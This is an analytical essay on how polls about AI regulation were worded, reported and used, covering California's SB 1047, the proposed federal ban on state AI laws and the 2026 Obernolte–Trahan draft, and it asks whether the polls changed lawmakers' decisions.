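In September AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition. The question listed the bill's main requirements, then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

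| Poll (2024) | Sample | What people read | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, phone and online | Safety tests to prevent disasters | 77% | Not given | Not given |
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians, online | Tests and liability, with arguments for and against | 59% | 20% | 22% not sure |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, online | Probably much the same as in July | 65% | 25% | 10% |
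| Chamber, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, online | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% | 26% neutral |
| Joint, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, online | The bill's requirements, with arguments for and against | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Net support is the share in favour minus the share against. It was −18 points in the Chamber poll (28 − 46) and +37 points in the joint poll (62 − 25), so the two differ by 55 points.

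The answer options explain some of the gap. The Chamber poll offered "neutral", while AIPI's July poll offered "not sure". But even if every neutral respondent had supported the bill, the result would have been 54% to 46%, or +8, which is still 29 points below the joint poll. Chance could account for about eight points in either direction. The legislature also amended the bill between the two polls, and the samples came from different places, but the description of the bill was probably the main cause.

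Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov survey for another group backing the bill, also supports this. It used almost the same description as the supporters' poll in May, but surveyed a different population, 1,136 voters nationwide, four months later. It found 78% support, a one-point difference from the May poll.

By then the bill had been amended to let the attorney general sue only if serious harm had happened or was imminent, but respondents still read the outdated description that a company could be held accountable for failing to test.

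### Was it a push poll?

Wiener called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen", and said it described a bill nobody had written. A push poll is a campaign call disguised as research. The caller spreads damaging claims to as many voters as possible and has little interest in the answers. According to AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' association, signs of a push poll include asking only a few questions, making thousands of calls, and giving a false name or none for the organisation calling.

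The Chamber poll had about 1,000 respondents, and a named firm published its results. It looks much more like message testing than a push poll. In message testing, a campaign tries out arguments on a small sample to find which ones work. Roll Call's *Please Don’t Call It a Push Poll* (2017) likewise distinguishes push polls from "push questions", which can be part of a legitimate survey even when they contain explosive or incorrect information.

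AAPOR is stricter about accuracy. It asks whether a message test includes false or misleading statements, and the sentence about startups was at least misleading, because most people would not call a company that spends $100 million to train one model a small startup. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The bill did include large penalties, but not for the companies the question described.

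The previous question probably made the problem worse, because it included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The state has roughly 18 million jobs in total.

Rosenblatt's memo reports that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions it prints asked whether people had that concern. The survey included a statement about the danger to jobs, and the memo presented that danger as the voters' own view. A message test can be good research for a campaign deciding what to put in its advertisements, but it estimates what people say after hearing the advertisement.

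### What the joint poll fixed

When two people who disagree about a bill write a poll together, each can strike out wording that favors the other side, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a trick. The joint poll also served as a check on AIPI's earlier polls. Net support was +39 in July, +40 in early August and +37 in the joint poll, so the earlier results do not seem to have depended much on Ball's absence.

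But Ball could not represent every opponent. The main argument against the bill in the joint question was about open-source AI and the concentration of power. Many businesses were more worried about costs and companies leaving the state, concerns that appeared in the July question but not in the joint one.

Later questions in the same poll gave the bill's supporters smaller leads than the earlier 37 points. After considering a longer set of arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, a lead of 26 points. After reading which well-known people and organisations were on each side, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, a lead of 15 points. These questions asked which side people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill, so the smaller leads may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Still, AIPI's headline,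 "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it", used the most favourable of the three results, while the last would have given a ratio of about 1.5.

A jointly written question also can't measure an opinion that people didn't have before the interview. Most respondents probably learned what the bill did from the question. None of the published SB 1047 questions asked how much people had already heard about the bill, but a later poll in another state did ask this about a similar bill.

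MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), sponsored by the AI company Anthropic, interviewed 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts. Only 13% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI, but 75% supported a proposal to make the largest companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Even if all of the 13% were in favour, more than four-fifths of the proposal's supporters (62% of voters) had not heard much about such efforts.

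Respondents didn't automatically support everything in the bill, though. Only 50% supported another part, which would have set up a fund for AI companies and research, and 31% opposed it. A pollster could therefore report 75% or 50% support for the bill, depending on which part the question described.

### Details and missing options

In AIPI's July poll, support was lower and more people were unsure when questions were more specific. Respondents supported general safety measures for advanced AI by 74% to 5%, with 20% unsure. Support fell to 53% for a new state division to oversee the companies, with 34% unsure. The bill had 59% support, but only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% didn't know.

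The same poll then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option. Sixty percent said it was just right. Many of them had presumably said they didn't know whether it should pass, and without the text of the bill they had little basis for judging whether it was strict enough.

Economic Security Project Action's national poll did something similar. When it asked whether people supported the bill, it offered "not sure" as an answer, and 10% chose it. When it asked whether the governor should sign, people could only say yes or no, and 80% said yes. Removing the option didn't favour the bill, since opposition rose from 12% to 20% while support rose only from 78% to 80%. But readers could mistake the 80% for a count of people who had a view about what the governor should do.

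### Mandates and a veto

Both sides' figures reached politicians through the press. Playbook's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a newsletter on California politics, reported in June that 77% of likely voters "support SB 1047" and named the group that had paid for the poll. In August, Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's result before the full results were public. Politico also noted that other polls had found very different views. The American Prospect published the wording of the Chamber's poll after one of its reporters obtained it.

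Campaigners described modest majorities in very strong terms. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called 59% support in July "an overwhelming majority" and a "decisive public mandate". Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Popularity of CA SB1047* quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, saying the poll was another example of how "the vast majority of the public" supported common-sense rules. His phrase describes the 74% who wanted safety measures more accurately than the 59% who supported the bill.

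AIPI openly says it runs polls to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Those aims give it a reason to publish the questions that help its cause, though advocacy groups also produce plenty of good research.

In August AIPI tried to use public opinion to settle particular clauses of SB1047. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, and AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that voters rejected them. It found that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only afterwards. It also found that 56% wanted to keep the proposed oversight division and 16% wanted to remove it. AIPI told policymakers to take note of an "undeniable public mandate".

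The legislature did the opposite on both points. It limited the attorney general to suing over harm that had happened or was imminent, and it replaced the division with a smaller board.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He cited no poll from either side in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but said that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

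### Barring state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's safety online, polled 1,022 voters with the firm Echelon Insights. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed the provision, and that 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

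The 59% figure is the better estimate of opposition. The longer statement combines two claims that almost everyone accepts with one disputed claim, and it describes the ban in the language its opponents use.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polled 763 voters with YouGov in June, and Toscano and Bailey (2025) reported the result in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. A repost of the release (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) says that Americans had been unaware of the moratorium provision when the House passed it. If so, many respondents may have formed their view of it during the interview.

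The ratio was the same in November, when some Republicans wanted to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found 57% against and 19% in favour. "Preemption" means that federal law overrides state law. According to the institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, the question was about "adding a provision to a military spending bill". A person could object to using a military spending bill for this and still prefer one national AI law to fifty state ones.

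Campaigners could quote two polls as opposite findings on whether California or the federal government should set AI policy. In the Chamber's 2024 poll, 51% of Californians said AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll a month later, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Many people probably think a national law would be best but a state law is better than none, which would be consistent with both results.

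In November 2025 a large group of House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders that "the American people reject" a ban on state AI laws. The letter (Matsui, 2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. As the letter describes it, the question was about whether there should be rules, not which level of government should make them, so the 80% could have included people who wanted strict federal rules and no state ones. The YouGov polls would have been better evidence for the claim.

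Other politicians have used different sources. At a House hearing that September, Raskin said in *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption* (2025) that opposition to the ban was "broad and bipartisan". As evidence, he cited letters from state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who knew what the provision was.

### Polls aimed at two members of Congress

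In spring 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, were negotiating a federal AI bill. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had Public Policy Polling survey voters in both districts.

Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the questions that pollsters asked 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's district. The pollsters told voters that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" laws protecting people from AI's most dangerous harms, "including massive loss to human life", then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. Keeping the laws was favored by 56% and weakening them by 16%, while 29% weren't sure.

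Surprisingly, as many as 16% chose to weaken laws against mass death. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have trusted Obernolte more than the question's description of the bill. The wording gave them no way to say that they supported the bill but disagreed with that description.

The poll was also conducted before the bill's text was public. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft on June 4 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026), about three weeks after the interviews in California. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) confirms that the draft would have overridden some state laws. But it also required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The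 poll told voters only about the state laws the bill would override.

Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), published on June 1, reported that 63% of 637 likely voters opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk, and 58% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who did so. The group urged Trahan to "back away from negotiations". She had signed the House Democrats' letter about six months before, so the campaigners could fairly question her, although the letter had objected mainly to blocking state laws with no federal protections in their place. Three days after the poll came out, the draft appeared with Trahan's name on it. The campaigners then published both districts' results together in Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

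Poll answers about future votes give campaigners little leverage over lawmakers. People told that a politician wants to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails" will often say that it would put them off, but on election day they also consider party, the candidate's record and the price of groceries. When AIPI asked Californians about their representative's support for SB 1047, 47% said it would make no difference to their vote.

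Polls can also offer lawmakers political cover. In *Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*, Toscano and Bailey told Utah's lawmakers that if they passed strict AI laws, they could "rest assured that Utahns are with them". Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Stanciuc (2026) reported a similar poll in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*.

### Government surveys

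Official surveys avoid some of these problems because they aren't run to promote a bill. The UK government has run its Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker since 2021, and interviews some people by telephone to include those who are rarely online. The European Commission's Eurobarometer produced the 2017 finding that 88% of people in the EU thought robots and AI required careful management.

Such surveys are useful for following trends, and their methods are usually better documented than those of campaigners' polls. But the answers tend to be too general to guide a choice between policies. "Careful management" could mean a strict law, a voluntary code or a new research institute, so a minister could cite the 88% in support of any of them. Governments also choose the questions, and one that wants people to adopt AI has more reason to ask what would make them trust it than whether they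 want it at all.

### Whether the polls changed anything

Citing a poll is easy to prove, since the letter or press release exists. Proving influence requires evidence that a lawmaker would have acted differently without it. The decisions so far don't offer much:

| Decision | What polls had found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amending SB 1047, August 2024 | 69% wanted enforcement before any harm | The legislature weakened enforcement before harm |
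| Signing SB 1047, September 2024 | 52% for signing and 14% for a veto in July | Newsom vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, July 2025 | About 3 to 1 against | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| White House order, December 2025 | 57% against preemption in a defence bill, 19% for | The White House moved against state AI laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 63% in Trahan's district against weakening laws | They published it with a three-year freeze on some state laws |

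Only the Senate vote matched the polls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, saying that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Before the vote, PYMNTS had reported the 3-to-1 poll alongside a petition with more than 60,000 signatures and pressure from state lawmakers and attorneys general, some of them from Republican-run states. The polls may have contributed to the result, but any of these influences could have produced it, and the state officials had the most to lose.

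Polls can influence a decision even when it goes against them. Without them, SB 1047 might have been weaker, or Newsom's message more dismissive. The White House order is also a loose comparison, because it did not do what the poll question described. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) cites the order and three of the institute's own surveys showing "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption. That opposition evidently did not stop the order.

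Better evidence would come from a lawmaker's private notes, or from an experiment in which a campaign sends district poll results to a random half of a legislature and compares how the two halves vote. The experiment would be fairly cheap for a group that already pays for the polls.

### How much weight a majority deserves

AIPI argues that the public has "valid concerns" about AI and that politicians who want to represent it must act. Voters don't need to be experts for this argument to hold, because people who will have to live with a danger have a claim to say how much of it they will accept. Airline passengers, for example, can demand safe aircraft without knowing how an engine works. On this view, the 75% in Massachusetts matter even though few of them had followed the bill.

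There is also a practical argument for listening to people who haven't read a bill, since lawmakers would otherwise hear mostly from people paid to read it. The American Prospect describes heavy lobbying by technology investors against a California bill and a letter from eight Democratic members of Congress urging a veto. Those opponents were better informed than most voters, but some also had money at stake.

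Critics can reply that nearly everyone wants to be safer, so a poll question that mentions biological weapons but no drawbacks will produce a majority for almost any measure. Wanting protection also doesn't show which law would provide it. Newsom and Wiener disagreed about whether the cost of training a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is, and a voter who first heard of SB 1047 from the pollster can't help them resolve that. Brookings, which thought opponents had misrepresented the bill, advised Newsom to decide based on its actual text and likely consequences.

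Each argument is right about a different question. Large majorities for safety rules in repeated polls are good evidence of what people want from their government, and a politician who rejects one safety bill should have to explain what they would do instead. Those majorities are weak evidence of what people think about liability, thresholds or who should enforce the rules. In Massachusetts, three-quarters of respondents supported a proposal in which companies report to the attorney general, but when they were then asked who should be mainly responsible for enforcement, 39% chose a separate agency and 33% chose the attorney general.

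On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which set transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. We can't tell from the 2024 polls on SB 1047 whether people who supported that bill were satisfied with SB 53 or thought it far too weak.
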